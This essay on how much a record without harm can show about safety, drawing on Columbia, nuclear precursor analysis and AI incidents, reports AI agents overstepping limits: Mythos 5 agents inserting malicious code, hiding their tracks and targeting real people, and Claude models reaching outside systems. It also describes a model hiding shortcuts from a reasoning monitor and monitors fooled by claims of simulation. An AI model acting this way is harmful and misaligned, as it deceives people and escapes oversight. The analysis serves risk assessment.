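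Investigators later found that foam had come off the space shuttle's external tank on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Because the orbiters it hit kept returning safely, NASA gradually began to treat the strikes as a repair job between flights rather than a threat to the crew. Managers could see from the number of damaged tiles how much work the technicians would have, and they took that number as evidence that the damage was manageable.

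In October 2002 another large piece of the bipod ramp came off and dented part of a booster rocket. Managers asked for a study of the cause but did not require an answer before the next launch. At the review for that launch, they accepted the argument that earlier foam losses had not endangered a flight. The next shuttle returned safely, and the deadline for the study slipped until after Columbia's launch.

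Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam from the same ramp hit the front edge of its left wing at roughly 500 miles an hour. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and tried several times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests. According to *Mission out of Control* (2024), shuttle managers had become convinced, "with little corroboration", that a foam strike could not be a concern. On 1 February, as Columbia returned through the atmosphere, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged edge. The orbiter broke up and all seven astronauts died.

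The case against the managers does not depend on the loss of the shuttle. The tank failed to meet a written requirement on most flights, and they had no test showing that the wing's front edge could withstand a large piece of foam. Hindsight bias can still make their job look simpler than it was. They dealt with many other faults, most of which never destroyed a shuttle, but a reader who knows about the accident will pick out the foam at once.

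### Telling resilience from luck

Surviving a hazard can be evidence of resilience, and without such evidence people could never learn that a safeguard works. A bridge that has stood through fifty floods is probably stronger than one that has never been through one, and its owner is right to worry less about the next flood.

The owner of a bridge that survives a flood needs to know what prevented the harm and whether it would do so again if the details were different. If the piers held against the full force of the water, that is evidence of the bridge's strength, but if a barge drifted past them with a metre to spare, the owner still doesn't know whether the bridge could survive a collision. The shuttle's foam strikes were more like the barge, because the damage depended on the size of the piece and where it hit. Most strikes that NASA knew about had damaged tiles, while the piece that fatally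 damaged Columbia hit a panel made of a different material. In July 2003, investigators fired foam at such a panel, a test NASA could have run years earlier, and it made a hole about 40 centimetres across.

It also helps to ask whether the system behaved as its designers predicted. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, discussed a seal that had burned a third of the way through. NASA staff had described this as a safety factor of three, since the seal could have burned three times as far before failing. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seal to burn at all. The burning showed they did not understand the joint, so they had no basis for predicting that the next seal would burn no further.

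A near miss can raise the calculated risk of an accident, which is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the chance that it then leads to disaster. Suppose engineers believe that foam will hit a spacecraft on one flight in 100, and that one strike in ten would destroy it. The risk is then one in 1,000 per flight. Over the next 20 flights, foam hits the spacecraft 16 times and never destroys it. The engineers could reasonably decide that strikes are less dangerous than they thought, perhaps that only one in 50 would destroy the spacecraft. But strikes now happen on 80% of flights, so the risk is 1.6% per flight, 16 times the original estimate. An engineer who notices only that the spacecraft survived will conclude that flying has become safer.

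### The AISI incident of July 2026

The AISI incident was also a near miss. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and work under conditions like a capable human attacker's, and had switched off the classifiers to see the models' full abilities. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across the 122 runs.

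| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code.

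Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so nine in 43 is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a fresh Mythos 5 agent would misbehave.

AISI believes the agents were trying to finish their task. Errors in the instructions led some to think the challenge could not be solved within its intended limits, but others went beyond those limits even though they had everything they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet, because AISI had not thought it clearly necessary for models with safety training.

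The project's maintainer stopped the worst attempt, and a member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. Some of the agents' actions had limited real-world effects, though in contained circumstances.

In one sense, the maintainer's refusal showed resilience, because open-source projects normally review strangers' code to catch such changes. For AISI, which had not arranged the review, the refusal was closer to luck. AISI has since replayed the incident, but replays can only show how often an agent attacks, not how often a maintainer would refuse.

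AISI's own account supports both readings of the escape. AISI calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and says it found the behaviour through its own procedures. That is true, but the alarm came late, and AISI also concedes that the escape was narrow. It acted on this more worrying reading by cutting internal access to the most capable models, planning an outside review, and announcing tighter network controls and live monitoring. So people do not always treat a near miss as a success, at least when it is this alarming.

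The quieter period before July is closer to the pattern in the experiments. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access during that time. Experience with an earlier model is weak evidence about a later one that can plan for longer and deceive people more skilfully.

Whether AISI had also normalised deviance depends on whether it had overlooked earlier warnings. NASA knew that foam was hitting its shuttles, while AISI says it had never before seen agents target real people in this way. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI went back and scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts, with close to four million messages, for similar behaviour. Any earlier cases there would be near misses that nobody had noticed. If there were none, AISI did have a clean record, though with less capable models.

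## What a record without harm can and cannot show

A record without harm limits how dangerous something can plausibly be. Statisticians estimate that limit with the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure in a single trial is at most about 3/n.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use an example from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent to make scans clearer, and the usual agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 people. In a report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients who received it had the reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new agent's risk, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one. Even if the two agents were equally dangerous,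 there would be about a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients had the reaction. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* reminds surgeons of the same rule and warns them not to assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. The limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, that happens when np = 3, so p = 3/n.

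In AISI's exercise of July 2026, for example, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs. The rule gives an upper bound of about 7% of runs for their rate. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one run of 35, or about 3%, so the clean record of these five models does not establish that they were safer than Sol.

Using the upper limit as a best estimate can lead people to underestimate a risk. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false-positive rate were at the upper limit of 3 in 13,000, the chance that Casey had the disorder would be 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues also took expert opinion into account and estimated the false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, which raised her chance to 5.3%. The upper limit seemed cautious about the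 test, but it made Casey's risk look smaller. Similarly, staff who assume that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at its upper limit may be too quick to dismiss its first real alarm.

### Counting attacks instead of users

The n in the rule of three must count actual tests of the safeguard. Suppose a chatbot with a million users has a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks. In its first year, 30 people seriously try to get past the filter and all of them fail. The upper limit on the filter's failure rate is then 3/30, or 10%. A developer who counted users would get 3 in a million, and one who counted days would get 3/365, or about 0.8%. Both figures are too low, because most users never test the filter and most days pass without an attack.

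Even 30 may be too high a count, because if all 30 people copied the same trick from the same forum, their attempts are closer to one trial of the filter than to 30. Developers also rarely know the true number of attacks, since they are most likely to miss the ones that got through.

For a record without harm to show that a safeguard will keep working, the past attacks must also resemble those it will face later. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability always depends on its surroundings, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Similarly, stopping 1,000 casual attackers doesn't show that a filter would stop a patient expert.

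### How much a clean year should change a reviewer's mind

A reviewer can use a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a clean record supports the claim that a safeguard works. The ratio is the chance of a clean record if the safeguard works, divided by the chance of one if it does not.

Suppose that serious attempts to cause harm with a model succeed half the time without a working safeguard and 5% of the time with one. Attempts come at random, two a year on average. Without a working safeguard, successes average one a year, and the chance of a clean year, meaning one with no successes, is e⁻¹, or about 37%. With a working safeguard, successes average 0.1 a year, and the chance of a clean year is e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%. A clean year is therefore about 2.5 times as likely if the safeguard works. The table compares this with a harm that people attempt once in ten years on average. The last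 column is for a reviewer who began with even odds that the safeguard works.

| Attempts expected per year | Chance of a clean year without a working safeguard | Chance of a clean year with one | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the safeguard works, given a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 99.5% | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |

The reviewer would need a little over three years without harm to become 95% sure that the safeguard works if there were two attempts a year, and about 65 years if there were one attempt every ten years.

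A year with harm is much stronger evidence than a year without it. With two expected attempts, at least one success is 6.6 times as likely if the safeguard does not work as if it does. For a reviewer who started at even odds, a harmful year lowers the probability that the safeguard works from 50% to about 13%. A reviewer who reacts more strongly to a harmful year than to a clean one is therefore not necessarily biased.

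Reviewers seldom know how many attempts to expect. Suppose a reviewer thinks two attempts a year and 0.1 attempts a year are equally likely. A year without harm raises the chance that the safeguard works only to about 59%. It also raises the chance that attempts are rare from 50% to about 60%, because a lack of attackers would also explain the absence of harm.

The example assumes that the safeguard does not affect the number of attempts. In practice, a well-known safeguard may deter attackers or send them to another company's model. The safeguard would then be partly responsible for the record without harm, and a reviewer who looked only at how often attempts succeed would underrate it.

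### Rare and extreme harms

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before AI companies did. A common requirement for critical systems on passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit is reasonable because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

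Littlewood and Strigini asked whether testing could show that software met such a standard. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about the software and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. The observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it a 50% chance of lasting another billion.

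A developer could instead point to its earlier successes. But if a development method's first n products all met their targets, and nothing else is known about the method, the chance that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 7, or about 14%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this estimate optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. A new AI model with unfamiliar abilities may also differ from earlier models in such ways.

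The rarer a harm is, the longer a record without it must be to show that a system is safe. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

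Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a death. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have caused about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the lack of deaths was almost worthless as evidence. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so a few million miles would be enough to learn something useful about them. Likewise, a clean record can be good evidence that an AI safeguard prevents everyday harm but weak evidence that it would prevent a disaster.

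A common objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, proposes asking how much test driving adds to the confidence a car's developer already had, since nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions. This question is more realistic, but the result then depends heavily on the earlier confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers who test a system for 1,000 hours and want even odds that it will run a million hours without failure must essentially have believed that it would before they began. For an AI safeguard, that belief would have to come from evidence such as hostile testing, because the clean record can't supply it.

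The record is even harder to interpret if a disaster would leave nobody to record it. Imagine 100 planets like Earth, 50 of which suffer a huge asteroid impact. Intelligent life later exists on all 50 planets that escaped but on only five of those that were hit. Observers on 50 of the 55 inhabited planets will find no trace of an impact. If observers on all 55 judged the chance of an impact by their own planet's past, their estimates would average about 9%, although the true chance was 50%.

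In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this observation selection effect the "anthropic shadow" (unrelated to the company Anthropic). Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it, and some think a person's own existence is evidence that they live in a safer world. For AI, the effect matters mainly for disasters that would kill nearly everyone. People will survive to record almost any lesser harm, although a start-up bankrupted by an accident may no longer answer surveys about its safeguards.

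### The year 2000 problem

When prevention succeeds completely, the result looks the same as if there had been nothing to prevent. In the 1990s many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars to find and repair these faults. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people decided that experts had exaggerated the danger. But a quiet New Year was likely whether the repairs had worked or most of them had been unnecessary, so it could not show which was true.

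Critics argued more convincingly that some countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few problems. This argument at least compares places that prepared more with places that prepared less. The comparison is imperfect because the less prepared countries may have depended less on old custom-made systems, and they could buy software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired.

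Engineers got stronger evidence before the deadline by setting the clocks of unrepaired systems forward and watching what happened. A system that failed this test needed repair, though the test could not show how much damage the fault would have done in use. Some of the spending could still have been wasteful. Developers can test an AI safeguard in a similar way, by making the same attacks on a model with the safeguard on and off.

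### Harm that nobody noticed

A record can also be clean because nobody saw the harm. In the example with two expected attempts a year, suppose reviewers would notice only one successful attempt in five. The likelihood ratio for a year without known harm then drops from 2.5 to about 1.2, and a reviewer who began at even odds should end at about 54% instead of 71%.

A search for incidents can easily miss one, as Anthropic found in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but the AI agent it used to find relevant transcripts had missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The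 first scan had missed a fourth incident, from January, because its transcript was in the set that was never scanned.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

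The wider search provides much better evidence than the first scan, mainly because it did not depend on someone's guess about which evaluations had internet access. Finding the four known cases again was a useful but small check. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still catch all four one time in 16, if it caught or missed each independently. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would not give a failure rate, because the search deliberately included huge numbers of transcripts in which Claude had no opportunity to attack anyone.

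An AI reviewer can also be misled by what it reads. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

Public lists of incidents have a similar weakness. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

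A safeguard can make harm harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without properly doing the task. Over the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, which looks like a success, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

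The model had probably not become more honest in its work, either. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26% during the same run, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If those signs are a fair measure, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A monitor that only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

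Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But the result is a good reason to check a model's work as well as its account of that work.

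### Safeguards against biological weapons

All of these problems affect the safeguards meant to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 Standard, which includes measures to keep the model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other leading developers have since adopted similar measures. By December 2026, about 19 months later, there had been no known biological catastrophe involving AI.

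We can apply the rule of three to this period by counting time rather than tests of the safeguard, because the question is how often catastrophes happen. With no catastrophes in 19 months, we can be 95% confident only that the underlying rate is below about two a year, which anyone would have believed without the record.

The record is even weaker evidence about whether the safeguards work. Serious attempts at mass killing with biological weapons are rare outside governments, and attackers still have to obtain, grow and spread a dangerous organism even if a model gives them good advice. Suppose that one such attempt involves a frontier model every ten years on average, and that it would succeed 10% of the time without safeguards and 1% with them. The likelihood ratio for 19 months without harm is then about 1.01 to 1. A reviewer who started at even odds would end with a 50.4% probability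 that the safeguards work.

More frequent attempts would make the record more informative, but there are other reasons to discount it. No such catastrophe was known before May 2025 either, when the safeguards were weaker, so the record does not show that anything changed. An attack can also take years to prepare, so someone who got useful help in 2025 may not have acted on it yet. The public might never hear of an attempt that failed in a private laboratory, or might never learn that a model had been involved.

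Sceptics cannot use the same record to argue that the safeguards are unnecessary. A safeguard that prevented one catastrophe in a hundred years would be very valuable, but most 19-month periods would pass without a catastrophe even if it were absent.

Direct tests can provide much more evidence than a record without harm, as can failed attempts and near misses if anyone detects them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the coverage of the model's misuse safeguards separately from their robustness against attack, and assesses both for biological harm. The distinction is useful because a filter might recognise every plainly worded dangerous question but miss the same questions when they are disguised. To be 95% confident that a filter misses fewer than one hostile request in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts without a miss. Testers can make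 that many attempts in days, while real attackers might not make as many in decades.

Such tests also have limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible since their earlier paper. The main doubt had therefore shifted from the number of trials to whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the method for recognising a failure. For a biology filter, the testers need to know how a determined attacker would phrase a request, and the graders need enough expertise to recognise an answer that would have helped the attacker.

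## Precursor analysis and the distance to an accident

A near miss is more useful as evidence if someone can work out how close it came to an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to do this for nuclear power plants since 1979. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme looks at precursors, which are events or conditions that would lead to severe damage to a reactor's core if certain further failures occurred. Such damage happens when the fuel overheats for lack of cooling. The programme estimates the conditional accident probability, which is the probability of core damage given the failures that have already occurred.

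The idea came from the Lewis Committee, an outside group that reviewed the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The study had estimated the risk of nuclear power from models of how a plant could fail, and in 1978 the committee recommended applying the same methods to events that had actually occurred at plants. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered core damage, and the programme began that summer. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004), the accident made the work urgent but narrowed it, because everyone wanted to know how close other plants had come to the same result.

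### From an event report to a probability

US law requires nuclear plant owners to report failures of safety functions and departures from what their licence assumes. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a contractor compares each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside electricity or the failure of a safety system, and drops about 85% of the reports. Analysts then review the rest, and can often rule an event out with a rough calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions.

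NRC analyzes the remaining events in detail, using a risk model of each plant. Each model contains event trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a power cut, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. Every path through the tree ends with a safe reactor or a damaged core.

The analysts adjust the model to match the event. If a pump failed, they treat it as failed, allowing only for the chance that the crew would have restarted it in time, as *An interpretation of accident precursor data* describes. Other systems keep their usual failure probabilities, even if they worked on the day. The result is the total probability of all the paths that end in core damage. A second analyst checks the result, and the plant's owner gets 30 days to comment on any event that counts as a precursor.

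Precursor analysis guards against outcome bias by keeping the usual failure probabilities for systems that worked. A backup generator that starts when needed might not have started on another day, so its success does not reduce its estimated failure probability to zero.

NRC calculates one of two figures for each event. If something disturbed the plant, it calculates the conditional core damage probability. If a safety system was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, it calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if its figure is at least one in a million, although the threshold is higher for some disturbances. An event is a significant precursor if its figure is at least one in a thousand, and NRC reports these to Congress.

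The most recent significant precursor on NRC's list, as of July 2024, occurred at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002. Nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel had cracked and leaked, and the lid had deteriorated. If the lid had failed, the plant would have needed its emergency cooling, which also had faults. Debris could have clogged the sump that collects spilled water for reuse, and the high-pressure pumps might not have worked properly with that water. NRC put the increase in the probability of core damage at 6 in 1,000. An analyst who considered each fault separately would have missed the danger of having them all at once.

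By NRC's figures, two events from the 1970s came much closer. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, an engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that cut power to safety systems. At Rancho Seco in California in 1978, an instrument failure led operators to let a steam generator boil dry. Crews shut both reactors down without core damage, so someone who looked only at results might count both events as successes. NRC gives them conditional probabilities of 40% and 30%. The exact figures are somewhat doubtful because the analysts who first scored these events used much cruder models than today's, but both events were clearly very dangerous.

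The programme also identifies near misses that nobody could see at the time. In one of NRC's examples, a reactor shuts down and everything works as designed. Twenty days later, a backup pump fails a routine test, and engineers find that it would also have failed during the shutdown if the plant had needed it. The analysts then go back and score the shutdown with the pump counted as broken.

Analysts have to decide which facts of an event to keep fixed and which to treat as luck. In 1979 the St. Lucie plant in Florida lost outside power during Hurricane David, and one of its emergency generators failed to start. The reactor was already shut down, which made the situation much safer. The analysts assumed a 75% chance that the same event could have happened with the reactor running, and scored it at 3 in 1,000. If operators always shut down well before a hurricane, that assumption is too pessimistic.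 Two careful analysts could disagree about this and get quite different figures for the same event.

### An example with an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent gets out of its sandbox. Three barriers, meaning safeguards or outside defences, still stand between this first failure and harm. A live monitor fails to stop such an agent 10% of the time, a network filter fails 20% of the time, and a human reviewer who has to approve the agent's changes fails 5% of the time. Harm follows only if all three fail. If they fail independently, the conditional accident probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

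That figure applies even if the monitor stops the agent immediately. If the monitor misses the agent and the filter stops it, an analyst has to take the monitor's failure as given, and the probability rises to 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Neither escape does any harm, but the second was ten times as likely to lead to an accident. These probabilities do not determine how to divide the credit among the barriers that held.

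A period with no escapes can score worse than an escape. Suppose agents escape once every 50 days on average, and someone accidentally leaves the monitor off for ten days. The expected number of escapes during those ten days is 0.2. The probability of harm would be about 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 with the monitor on and about 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 with it off. The mistake therefore adds about 0.0018, which is more than the 0.001 for an escape with all three barriers in place. Yet if no agent escapes during the ten days, few people will consider the mistake a near miss.

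All these figures depend on the barriers failing independently, which is probably wrong. An agent that has got past the monitor and the filter is likely to be good at disguising what it does, and the reviewer may trust work that has set off no alarms. If the reviewer fails half the time when the other two barriers have failed, the probability of harm after an escape is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, ten times the first estimate. The reviewer could still have a 5% failure rate overall, because only 2% of escapes get past both of the other barriers.

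Nuclear engineers know this problem well. *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) points out that a safety system's probability of failure generally differs between accidents and normal conditions. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that the usual calculations underestimate the risk because they cannot account for dependence between a reactor's protections and the disturbances they must handle.

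Testers can measure some of this dependence for an AI system by running attacks through all the barriers in order. In this example, about 100 of 5,000 realistic escapes would get past the monitor and the filter. If the reviewer then approved about 50 of those 100 instead of about five, the testers would know that the figure that assumed independence was far too low. Testing the reviewer separately on ordinary cases would not reveal this.

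### Adding up precursors

Precursors can also help estimate how often accidents happen. The simplest method is to add up their conditional probabilities and divide by the total operating time. Suppose 200 AI systems run for a year without an accident but with 35 precursors: 30 with a probability of 0.001, four with 0.02 and one with 0.1. The sum is 0.21, and dividing by 200 gives about one accident per 950 system-years. By the rule of three, the lack of accidents alone would show only that the rate was probably below one per 67 system-years. The precursors give a more precise estimate, but only if the conditional probabilities are roughly right.

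Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, applied this idea to about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail and found 169 precursors, 52 of which they called significant. They estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years.

The estimate caused an argument because it was several times higher than those from most risk models. The nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, reviewed the work and concluded that the figure was about 30 times too high. Minogue (1983), then head of the NRC's research office, summarised the dispute in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*.

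One problem with adding up conditional probabilities is double counting. Suppose agents get out of a sandbox 100 times, and the only remaining barrier is a monitor that fails 10% of the time. About ten escapes will cause harm. An analyst using this method gives each of the 90 harmless escapes a score of 0.1, for a total of 9, and each of the ten harmful ones a score of 1, for a total of 10. The sum is 19, nearly twice the true number of accidents, because the analyst has counted the monitor's failure rate once as a forecast and again as a result. With two barriers in a row, the same method can nearly triple the true number.

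The analyst could avoid this by giving all 100 escapes a score of 0.1, however they ended, for the correct total of 10. Minarick and Kukielka instead counted Three Mile Island as an accident that had happened, and it made up about half of their estimate. A preface to their report includes the question of whether anyone could say, given the conditions of early 1979, that such an accident should be expected once every four years or once every hundred.

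Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, confirmed that the simple sum overestimates the accident rate and proposed a Bayesian method that uses data on successes as well as failures. Other estimators are named after Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens (1990) and Vicki Bier (1993). *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares these with the simple sum for 1990 to 1993, but notes that the size of any method's error is unknown because the true frequency is unknown. Bier and Yi (1995), in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, avoided this problem by using simulations, in which the researcher sets the true frequency.

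Incomplete models are a more serious problem because better arithmetic cannot fix them. The first event trees covered only four kinds of disturbance at two general types of reactor. They could represent the broad course of the Three Mile Island accident, but risk models of the time dealt poorly with harmful operator actions like the ones taken there. Later models were much more detailed, yet in 1990 NRC's analysts found 28 precursors and could not analyse another 53 potentially significant events, either because analysis was impractical or because they lacked the information. Reyes (2004) reports in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* that NRC's models captured 80% to 85% of the core damage frequency in the plant owners' models, but neither set of models can include a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

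Defenders of the programme can reply that precursors help to find these gaps. Sattison notes that if an event does not fit anywhere in the model, the model may be inadequate. An organisation that only modelled accidents in advance would discover the inadequacy later, perhaps from an accident.

Critics also objected that the plants had changed. After the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island, the NRC and plant owners made many improvements, so a rate from the 1970s is weak evidence about a plant in 1983. The industry's review counted the expected effect of these improvements, which partly explains its much lower figure. It also added operating time up to 1982 but no precursors from after 1979, which unfairly lowers the rate.

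Minogue accepted that the old figures were going out of date. He argued that if one assumed the repairs had worked and left out the three worst events, the precursor estimate was not inconsistent with the average of published risk models, about 0.3 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. But assuming the repairs had worked is itself a judgment that a safeguard worked. Later precursors provided some evidence for it, since the estimate for 1980 and 1981 was only 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years.

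The later record fits the lower figure better. No US commercial reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island, in very roughly 4,000 reactor-years of operation. The chance of such a record would be about 0.1% at a rate of 1.7 per 1,000 reactor-years, the bottom of the original range, and about 53% at 0.16 per 1,000. The record cannot show how much of the difference between the rates is due to the improvements and how much to an original estimate that was too high.

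Minogue's best reply was that the programme should not be judged by the accident rate it estimated. He called the core damage frequency the least reliable of its results, because each further step along an event tree relies more on extrapolation and less on observation. The estimated failure rate of one important cooling system came from eight events. He considered ranking events the most reliable use of the programme. An analyst whose figures are all five times too high can still tell which 50 of 19,400 events deserve attention first.

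Even a ranking can mislead. In 1980, a reactor at Browns Ferry failed to shut down properly on command, but the event scored only about 3 in 10,000, mainly because the shutdown system had worked fairly recently. Minogue still considered it a precursor of considerable importance because of what it revealed about that system.

### Applying the method to frontier AI

The nuclear programme's analysts had the advantage of studying one kind of accident at reactors of a few basic designs. They received reports in a standard format, and NRC inspectors stationed at every plant could easily notice if an owner failed to file one. Sattison lists what a precursor programme needs, including a recognised authority to run it, protection for people who disclose problems, stable criteria for choosing events, and risk models mature enough for analysts to be confident they have found the possible accident sequences.

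Frontier AI has no agreed list of accident sequences. For example, an analyst studying the AISI incident of July 2026 could treat the agent's attempt to insert malicious code and the missing safeguards as facts, but would then have to define the accident. It might be the maintainer accepting the code, someone installing it, or serious damage to a user's computer. Each definition puts different barriers between the attempt and the accident, and gives a different probability that the accident would have happened.

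The analyst would also need to know how often these barriers fail. No one has established how often a maintainer approves disguised code when several fake identities press for it. The incident was fairly far from its first stage of harm if that rate is 1 in 50, but very close if it is 1 in 3. Developers have better figures for their classifiers, but these usually come from testing a classifier alone, and multiplying such figures can give a badly misleading result, as the three-barrier example shows.

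Attackers make the dependence worse. An attacker can wait until a monitor is down, whereas the timing of a storm doesn't depend on whether a power plant's generator is under repair. Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose 10% of them are experts who get past either of two filters half the time, while the rest get past each filter 1% of the time. On average, each filter misses 5.9% of attackers. If the filters failed independently, about 0.35% of attackers would get past both, but the true share is about 2.5%, and nearly all of those who succeed are experts. This can happen even if the filters share no technical flaw. An AI agent that looks for ways around its own restrictions creates the same problem.

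Another difficulty is that AI models change quickly. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so its owner can use the lessons of a slow analysis. In 2004, the NRC aimed to finish its analyses within 4 to 12 months, and complex cases took longer. It did not issue its preliminary analysis of Davis-Besse for review until September 2004, more than two years after the discovery. In that time, an AI developer may have replaced the model, and the old figures might not apply to its successor.

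These problems rule out a trustworthy accident rate for frontier AI for now, but they matter less for more modest uses. A developer could define one narrow accident, such as an agent sending customer data outside the company, test each barrier against it in sequence, and repeat the tests for every new model. Even if the resulting probabilities were only right to within a factor of ten, the developer could use them to distinguish an escape that three working barriers could still have stopped from one that a single tired reviewer happened to catch. An organisation without the data for this can use a severity scale instead, which does not need a full risk model.

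### Proposals for AI incidents

Early work on AI incidents focused on causes. In *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents*, a project for a 2024 course on AI alignment, Mylius proposed using language models to read incident reports and infer what had probably gone wrong. This could help identify first failures common to many reports, but it would not show how close any event came to something worse. If a report includes the outcome, a model might also be as biased by it as a human reader.

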